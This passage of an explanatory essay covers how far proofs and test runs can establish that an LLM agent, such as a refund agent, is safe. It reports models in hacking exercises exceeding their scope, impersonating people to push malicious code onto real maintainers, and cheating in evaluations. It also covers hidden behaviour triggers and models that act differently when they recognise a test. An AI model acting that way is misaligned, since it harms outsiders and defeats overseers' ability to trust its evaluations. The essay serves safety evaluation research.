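The language model inside the refund agent is one particular program too, so none of these theorems rules out a proof about it. The owner might want to show that no text makes the model request a refund above the cap. In complexity theory, determining whether any input leads to a given output is called a satisfiability problem.

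Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied this question for transformer encoders, networks that read a text and classify it. Most language models are also transformers. No method can answer the question in every case for the kinds of encoder that theorists usually study. If the encoder uses numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, the question becomes decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, which means that any general method needs exponentially growing time on some networks. Limiting the length of the text also makes the question decidable, but the general problem remains hard.

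*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern for a rival architecture. Satisfiability is decidable when the model uses fixed-width numbers but undecidable in general, which the paper proves by a reduction from the halting problem.

Like Rice's theorem, these results concern whole classes of networks, and a particular network may be easier to verify. Researchers hold an annual competition to test how much easier it is in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A typical task is to prove that no small change to a picture of a handwritten digit changes the network's label for it.

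The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes limits on what each layer of the network can output for a whole region of inputs at once, and uses those to compute limits for the next layer. In the crudest form of this method, if *x* lies between 1 and 2, then *x* − *x* lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 1 = 1. The true answer is 0, but the calculation treats the two *x*'s as unrelated. Splitting the region at 1.5 and calculating each half separately shrinks the limits to −0.5 and 0.5. α,β-CROWN starts with much tighter limits that account for how each value depends on the input, and splits the problem into cases if those limits are still too loose, but each round of splitting can double the number of cases.

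Rounding causes another difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact real numbers, while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues therefore tightened the competition's rules for checking counterexamples in 2026, but they admit that a case very close to the boundary can still change from "violation" to "no violation" depending on how the computer runs the network.

They describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem despite years of effort. Even complete success on the digit task would cover only small changes to one picture, in a single pass through the network. An agent makes many passes during a conversation, and each one depends on what the model and the customer have written so far. Sifakis argues that such local results give no basis for verifying the safety of a whole system, because we lack mathematical models of how these networks behave comparable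 to those we have for conventional software.

### Writing down good conduct

Even if someone solved those problems and could prove any true statement about a language model's outputs, the owner would still have to decide which statement to prove.

Some rules are easy to write exactly. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning an agent's actions with formal verification, expresses rules as logical formulas over the agent's tool calls. One example requires every call that cancels a reservation to come after a call that looked up the same reservation. A computer can check this by comparing two reservation numbers. The cancelling tool also takes a reason as an input, which the formula doesn't restrict. A rule that the reason must be a good one would be much harder to formalise.

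Sifakis distinguishes between technical and non-technical systems. For a controller that turns a measured distance into a speed, engineers can define a correct output as a mathematical relation between the two numbers. For a language model, even checking the answer that Paris is the capital of France requires knowledge of the world, and whether an answer is fair or appropriate depends on who is judging. The refund cap is a technical requirement in this sense, but "Treat customers fairly" is not, and someone would have to replace it with something more exact before a theorem prover could be used on it.

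Language models can attempt the translation, but they still make many mistakes. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Even a valid proof proves the wrong thing if the translation is wrong. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, so the exact percentages may not hold up. They also found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning all at once while leaving the agent useful.

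### A model of the customers

The induction for the refund tool needed no model of the customers, because it covered every request they could make. The same approach works for other rules about the agent's own actions, such as the rule about looking up a reservation first.

A proof fails for rules about the world. "Never refund a parcel that arrived" depends on where the parcel is, which the agent knows only from the courier's records and the customer's word. If the proof must allow for every possible error in those records, no agent that pays refunds can be proved to follow the rule. The owner has to assume something, perhaps that the courier never marks a delivered parcel as lost, and the guarantee holds only if that assumption is true.

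Liveness properties often need assumptions about people as well. If a customer may stop replying at any moment, no agent can guarantee that it will resolve every complaint. A proof would have to assume that customers answer the agent's questions, and we can't check that assumption by reading the agent's code.

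## How much confidence can a sample of test runs give?

An owner who has no proof may still be able to get a statistical bound by treating the test conversations as a sample, much as a pollster treats a thousand voters.

### Three divided by the number of runs

Suppose the agent breaks the refund cap in a fraction *p* of all conversations, and that violations in different conversations are independent. The probability that one conversation has no violation is then 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* conversations have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

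A large *p* would make a long clean record very surprising. If the agent broke the cap in 1% of conversations, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 of them without a violation. The owner can reject every value of *p* that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

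*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 10,000 clean conversations, the limit is 0.03%, so a shop with a million conversations a day can't rule out 300 violations a day.

The 95% describes the test procedure. An agent with a failure rate above 0.03% has at most a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this agent has a failure rate below 0.03%, which would also depend on what the owner knew beforehand. The rule also holds only if the owner runs the suite once. An agent that fails 0.03% of the time will pass the whole suite about once in twenty attempts, so an owner who keeps rerunning it will eventually get a run with no violations. If the owner instead accepts one violation in the 10,000 tests and reports it, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.047%.

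To show that the agent fails less than once in a billion conversations, the owner needs about three billion conversations without a failure. Running one per second would take 95 years. Running a thousand at once would cut this to five weeks, but at one cent per conversation, the test would still cost $30 million.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. Civil aviation required some equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that this requirement is not extravagant, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

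In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in ten billion hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

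Extrapolating the improvement from bug fixes doesn't help much. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Software can have a failure probability even though it doesn't wear out and a given program is either right or wrong on a given input. Butler and Finelli attributed the randomness to the surroundings that supply the inputs. The same refund agent would therefore have a different failure rate with different customers.

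They also found an exception. A system that receives one input a month, but that engineers can test ten times a second, would need only 16 days of testing. They set such systems aside because flight controllers handle ten or more inputs a second in normal use. The refund agent is closer to the exception, since the owner can run many simulated conversations at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the judging of results can be trusted. If the shop's judge misses half of all violations, for example, 10,000 runs with no reported violations only support an upper limit of 0.06% on the violation rate.

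The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini also gives a rule for predicting the future from a clean record. Somebody who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *n* clean runs should expect the next *m* to be clean as well with probability

*n*/(*n* + *m*).

After 10,000 clean conversations, the probability that the next 1,000 are all clean is 91%, and the probability that the next 10,000 are all clean is 50%. At a million conversations a day, the shop would have about a 1% chance of getting through its first day without a violation. These estimates are too pessimistic if the owner has some reason to think the agent might never fail, because the "no opinion" assumption gives no weight to a violation rate of exactly zero.

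The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. With no deaths at all, the answer is

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own by then. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just putting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because testers would need to observe roughly 96 deaths.

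Common failures are much easier to bound. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so fewer than two million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a car crashes no more often. Similarly, a few hundred conversations will show whether the refund agent is usually polite, but not whether it breaks the cap once in a million conversations.

### Adding what the owner already knows

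All these numbers treat the system as a complete stranger. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, replied to Kalra and Paddock with a method that combines driving with earlier evidence. The assessor names a design goal *g*, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and a probability *θ* that the car meets it. To be cautious, the method then assumes the least helpful situation consistent with this. If the car meets the goal, it only just does so, and if it doesn't, its failure rate is barely above the limit *b* that the assessor wants to establish. After *n* clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is

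*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that the car is as safe as a human driver needs 69 million failure-free miles to become 95% sure. One who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure.

The formula also applies to the refund agent. Suppose the design goal is at most one violation in a million conversations, and the owner wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. An owner who starts out 90% sure that the agent meets the goal needs about 2,500 clean conversations instead of 10,000, while one who starts out only 10% sure needs about 17,200. No number of clean conversations can support a limit below one in a million, because the owner started with no opinion about rates lower than the goal.

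In this method, a single failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, one death during testing raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles. An assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion miles after one death.

The conclusion then depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. The refund tool that blocks payments above the cap is a good example, since its owner has a proof of its logic and the main doubt is whether the proof fits the real system. A good record on earlier projects is weaker evidence. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the next project a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes in *n* projects. Reaching 90% takes eight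 successes without a failure, and the next project has to be similar to the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

Another reply is to ask for less confidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for aircraft. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had flown over 62 million times. But the first certificate only has to cover, say, six months of flying by a small fleet. If those months go well, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) develop this approach for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. The shop could start with 1,000 real conversations and expand gradually. The weakness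 is that the first customers or passengers take part in a test whose result nobody knows yet.

### What counts as one run

The rule of 3/*n* requires independent runs, and an agent with memory can easily break that requirement. Suppose the shop loads a new policy file every morning, and one file in a hundred contains a mistake that makes the agent overpay everyone. If the owner runs all 10,000 tests on one morning, they all use the same file, so there is a 99% chance that every test passes even though the agent fails 1% of the time.

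*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses such cases with a simple model. Each test fails with probability *x*, and if it fails, the next test also fails with probability *λ*. If *λ* = *x*, the tests are independent, and the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If *λ* = 1, all the tests have the same outcome, and the chance is 1 − *x* however large *n* is.

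They then consider an assessor who mostly believes the tests are independent but gives a 5% probability to their tending to pass or fail together. In the most cautious analysis, the assessor's confidence rises with the number of clean tests, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero. A few thousand clean runs suggest a good system, but an extremely long clean record also fits a bad system whose tests all pass or fail together, and more tests of that kind can't show which system it is.

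Salako and Zhao consider independence a reasonable assumption when the software and its surroundings effectively reset between tests. But resetting the refund agent after every conversation would hide violations that build up over several visits. The owner can avoid this by resetting only between customers, so that each run contains everything one customer does. If the 10,000 conversations come from 1,000 customers with ten each, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3% of customers. This is higher than the limit of 0.03% of conversations, but it applies to the rule the owner cares about.

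Counting turns instead of conversations would give a smaller limit on the violation rate, even though the chance of a violation in any turn depends on what has already happened in the conversation. Ten thousand conversations of 20 turns contain 200,000 turns, which suggests a limit of 0.0015% per turn. One thousand conversations of 200 turns would give the same limit. But if the agent forgets a refund after 50 messages, only the longer conversations can reveal it.

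Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggested in 1993 that the requirement for aircraft be stated per flight instead of per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. Butler and Finelli noted that an error can corrupt a program's internal state and affect later outputs. They also noted that if the failure probability changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

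Variations on one test case cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by office agents, derives its cases from 76 source tasks. It calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks with all their cases, so that related cases don't count as separate evidence. In the extreme case, where an agent fails either every variation of a task or none, ten thousand clean runs based on 76 tasks would count as only 76 runs, and the limit would be about 4%.

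Even whole customer records can depend on each other. If one customer finds a phrase that gets extra refunds and posts it online, thousands of others may try it the next day.

### The same agent and the same customers

The rule also assumes that the agent doesn't change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. If the model is replaced or the agent learns from its customers, it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies.

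Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Interaction makes this difference larger. In Quan and colleagues' tests, the same model broke far more rules once the simulated customers varied how they gave information. Last year's customer messages can't replace live customers, because people wrote them in reply to someone other than the agent being tested.

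Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more clean miles a self-driving car needs when it moves to a new city after 69 million clean miles in the old one. It needs none if the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, another 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident of that, and another 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 200 clean scenarios in the new setting give 84% confidence. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence only to 90%, where it levels off.

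Records from real use avoid the problem of artificial customers, but they need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether a car should brake. If the log records each error without stating whether the monitor missed a hazard or raised a false alarm, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The shop would have the same problem if its log didn't distinguish wrongful refusals from illegal refunds.

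### A trigger that testing rarely meets

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far a mismatch between testing and use can mislead a tester. Srivastava considers an agent that behaves badly only on certain inputs, called triggers, and replies to all other inputs exactly as a safe agent would. Triggers make up at most a fraction *ε* of test inputs but at least a fraction *δ* of inputs in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose buyer lives in a snowy region.

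Let *L* be how much worse the average outcome is on triggers than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester draws *m* inputs independently from the test conditions, looks at the outputs, and estimates the average harm in use. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error is at least

(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ

for either the unsafe agent or its safe counterpart. The proof compares the two:

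1. Their average harm in use differs by at least *δL*.
2. With probability at least (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, none of the *m* test inputs is a trigger. The two agents then produce the same transcripts, so the tester has no way to tell them apart.
3. Any estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint for one of the agents, and therefore off by at least *δL*/2. If a fair coin decided which agent the tester got, this would happen half the time, for an average error of at least *δL*/4.
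4. Multiplying by the probability in step 2 gives the bound. The error for the worse of the two agents is at least as large as the average over both.

The third step's lower bound on the tester's error could be twice as large, because the same estimate has to be used for both agents. Its two errors therefore add up to at least *δL*, and their average is at least *δL*/2.

Suppose the shop tests its agent almost entirely in English and then opens in Mexico. One test conversation in 10,000 is in Spanish, compared with half of the real ones, and the agent breaks the cap in every Spanish conversation but in no others. Then *ε* = 0.0001, *δ* = 0.5 and *L* = 1. With 1,000 test conversations, the minimum error is

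(0.5/4) × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. More tests gradually reduce it:

| Test conversations | Chance of meeting the trigger | Minimum average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.046 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.006 |

The 30,000 in the last row comes from solving the zero-failure rule for the number of tests, which gives 3/*ε* = 30,000. The rule still holds under test conditions, so an owner with 10,000 clean conversations can conclude that the agent fails in at most 0.03% of conversations like the tested ones. But it would be a mistake to apply that limit in Mexico. If Spanish were as rare in use as in testing, *δ* would equal *ε*, and the minimum error for 1,000 tests would fall from 0.11 to about 0.00002.

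### Testers who choose their questions

An owner who thought of Spanish would simply test it. Srivastava therefore also considers adaptive testers, who choose each input freely in the light of earlier replies. The minimum error is then

(*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*).

With the same numbers, this bound is 0.0000225, about 5,000 times smaller than the bound for passive testing. The proof scatters the triggers at random to defeat a clever tester, so every input has the same small chance *ε* of being one. But this also makes triggers rare in use, on average, so the agent does little harm and a tester who always guessed "zero" would be off by only about 0.0001. Srivastava's abstract describes the result as a limit on every black-box evaluator, but for adaptive testers this theorem only rules out very precise estimates. Such precision can still matter for a rule without exceptions, since 0.0001 means 100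 violations in a million conversations.

Srivastava gets a large gap against adaptive testers by adding the cryptographic assumption that trapdoor one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The agent misbehaves when a message contains two strings *x* and *π* such that *f*(*π*) = *x*, where *f* is one of these functions. Whoever has the key can produce a matching *π* for any *x*, so every message in use can be a trigger. A tester without the key has to guess, and with 128-bit strings each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The tester must also be unable to compute *f*, because otherwise it could pick any *π* and compute the matching *x*.

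Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. A simpler construction doesn't need them. If the agent has a combination lock like Moore's, and all the real customers know the combination but the tester doesn't, the tester faces the same odds. Both versions require somebody to sabotage the agent by hiding a trigger in it and giving its users the key, which doesn't fit an ordinary shop.

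Srivastava proposes using a probe inside the model to detect whether the trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the trigger is active and when it isn't, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. However, the theorem assumes that the tester can draw samples from real use. A tester who has such samples and can judge the agent's replies to them needs only about 740 to reach the same precision by counting failures without a probe, so most of the benefit comes from access to real conditions.

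Srivastava also cautions that the theorems concern worst-case agents and don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers. But a model that can tell a test from a real customer, as some apparently can, could have such a trigger without anyone planting it. If it behaved badly only when it believed the customer was real, *ε* would be close to 0 and *δ* close to 1.

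## Do agents behave in use as they did under test?

A limit such as 3/*n* holds for real customers only if the agent behaves with them as it did with the simulated ones. Fixed weights don't ensure this, because the agent's behaviour also depends on chance, the task and everything it has read so far.

### Passing once and passing every time

Testers can measure the effect of chance by repeating a test. In *τ-bench* (2024), a set of tasks in which agents serve simulated customers, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^*k*. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If *p* is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task in one attempt, then

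pass^*k* = the average of *p*ᵏ over all tasks.

Any task with *p* below 1 contributes less as *k* grows, so the measure falls towards the share of tasks that the agent never fails.

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while another always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. Both succeed in 90% of runs. If each task is attempted eight times, the first agent succeeds every time on about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), while the second still does so on 90%. An owner can avoid the second agent's failures by not giving it the task it can't do, but this wouldn't work for the first, which can fail at any task.

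Real agents lie between these extremes. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

Models in 2026 also vary from run to run, including in whether they break rules. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research organisation, ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If we count the other 34 runs as passes, we can estimate pass^*k* as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only passes. For *k* = 2, this is (34/43) × (33/42) = 62%.

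| Runs (*k*) | Chance that all of them are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 7% |

A tester who ran the exercise once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Twenty-five scenarios

Repeating a test gives no information about tasks outside it. Suppose a testing company runs several models through 25 scenarios in which they could cheat, and publishes how often each one did. One model cheats in 0.8% of runs, another in 4.1% and a third in 62.8%.

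Very different patterns of cheating can produce the same average rate. If all 25 scenarios have the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in one of every 25 runs in each scenario. A score of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which the model cheats a fifth of the time. A model that scores 62.8%, however, must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

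Suppose another model never cheated in any of the scenarios. If they were a random sample of the tasks that customers set, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the model cheats in at most about 11% of such tasks, however often the company repeated each scenario. But they probably aren't, since people who write tests for cheating look for situations in which a model is likely to cheat. The results would therefore be better evidence for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them will cheat elsewhere. Models with cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8% would very likely still differ if the scenarios changed, but models with rates of 0.8% and 4.1% might not.

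UK AISI measured how often models cheated in its own hacking exercises. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model UK AISI tested for this sometimes tried to cheat. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With 475 runs per model, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points from chance alone, so most of these differences could be noise. UK AISI treats its rates as lower limits because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some.

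### Longer conversations

Many tests put a complete request in one message, but people tend to explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions, such as a request for a piece of code, into fragments that a simulated user revealed one per turn. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received everything at once.

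Most of the drop came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on a task got only slightly worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that the models guessed at missing details early in the conversation and then relied on those guesses, even after the user had supplied the facts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% may not hold for current ones. But an agent that relies too heavily on its own earlier conclusions can be dangerous after hours of work, as UK AISI discovered in July 2026.

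### An exercise with no permitted solution

In the exercise, the model had to break into a small simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. UK AISI deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from hacking, because the aim was to find out what the model can do. A single success is enough to establish that. UK AISI calls finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity "a significantly harder scientific problem".

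The instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended route. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. When those failed, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project that one of the test machines seemed to use. The project's maintainers had nothing to do with the exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes how the model emailed them while posing as a human user, then created a second identity to vouch for the change. The maintainers rejected the change, and the model was still pressing them when it used up its token budget.

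UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that the incident was discovered on 28 July, when the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. UK AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise by several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

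Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen this kind of pressure on real people in any earlier incident or internal test. In tests before release, it had found Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

In an analysis of four other incidents from its own tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

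The generally available version, Claude Fable 5, would probably have behaved better, since Anthropic found that its safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The figure of nine runs out of 43 comes from testing a model without its safeguards in an exercise that it could hardly complete honestly, so it can't be used to estimate how often customers would see anything like this.

### Replays with altered information

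Mythos 5 often described its targets as part of the simulation. If it attacked them only because it mistakenly believed this, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. UK AISI's full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this by replaying the run.

A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software running the model periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

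After about four such additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every observed run. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A tester who had only asked questions would have rated them well. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, answers and actions clearly differed in only three models.

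In Anthropic's replays, information about possible harm had a much larger effect early in the run than once the attack was underway. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when the transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers.

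The starting point probably explains much of the difference, since UK AISI's replays began when the model was about to submit its code. Anthropic also changed the model's own reasoning, while UK AISI added facts to a summary. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Anthropic's "momentum" hypothesis, that the model takes its notes and past actions as a sign that somebody has approved what it is doing. If this is right, a test that starts with a fresh conversation can miss behaviour that appears only after hours of work.

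Another of Anthropic's incidents supports the same conclusion. During a test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run, without the preceding context, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to read the evidence as a sign of a real system than the model had been during the task.

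Replays have weaknesses as evidence. A language model invented the responses from the outside world, and the model under test may have noticed that they weren't real. Anthropic's comparisons with other models started from a transcript that Mythos 5 had written, which those models might never have produced. Both organisations also relied on language models to classify transcripts, and both studied only hacking exercises, so the percentages don't apply to refunds.

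### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured it by giving models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asking which came from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

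This measures what a model can recognise when asked, but a model may not think about the question during a task, so researchers also read the reasoning it writes as it works. The two methods can give very different results. In a simulated exercise by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time.

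Written reasoning can also be incomplete. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

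Under test, a model may behave better than it would in use if it thinks its conduct is being checked, or worse if it thinks the people and computers around it are imaginary and so sees no harm in attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues call the second belief simulation awareness and measure it separately. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in less than 10%.

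Järviniemi and colleagues ran a simulated exercise with 100 scenarios, each with a permitted target and an opportunity to attack somebody else. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Newer Anthropic models tried this much less often: Opus 5 in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But these newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

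Suppose a model passes 100 independent runs without a violation. The 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is then about 3%. But if it recognised the test in 90 of those runs, and would have behaved well in them whatever it does in real use, only the other ten are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. With ten clean runs, the limit rises to about 26%. This is a mild version of Srivastava's agent, which has a trigger that rarely appears in testing.

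GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulties in carrying out the attack, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly cited the scope of the task or the risk of harm. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier, so its score may deserve less trust than Opus 5.5's.

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a good result more than a bad one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said its surroundings were simulated, partly because some models say the same thing in real use. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

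### What the tests got right

Tests did find these failures. UK AISI's own exercise exposed the July behaviour, although no one noticed it until there was a security alert. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 18 incidents from METR's capability tests.

Testers had also seen this kind of failure before the incident became public, but only in milder forms. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials without permission, and that Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. In July 2026 UK AISI described another exercise that a mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's infrastructure.

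Tests built after the incidents gave fairly similar results about which models behave worst. Anthropic recreated its software-library incident in a simulation and measured how often each model took a severely harmful action. The table compares those results with the results from UK AISI's 100 scenarios and Anthropic's replays of the July run.

| Model | Anthropic's rebuilt exercise | UK AISI's 100 scenarios | Replays from early in the July run |
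|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 30% | 0.3% | between 0% and 13% |
| Opus 5 | about 30% | 1% | not reported |
| Opus 5.5 | not reported | 0% | between 0% and 13% |

Mythos 5 is the worst in every column, so any of these tests would have identified it as the model to worry about. But the rates carry over poorly from one test to another. Opus 5 misbehaved in about 30% of runs in one exercise and 1% in another, although both involved hacking tasks that tempted it to attack outsiders. An owner choosing between two models can learn something from a large difference in their test results, but shouldn't expect either model to match its test rate in the shop.

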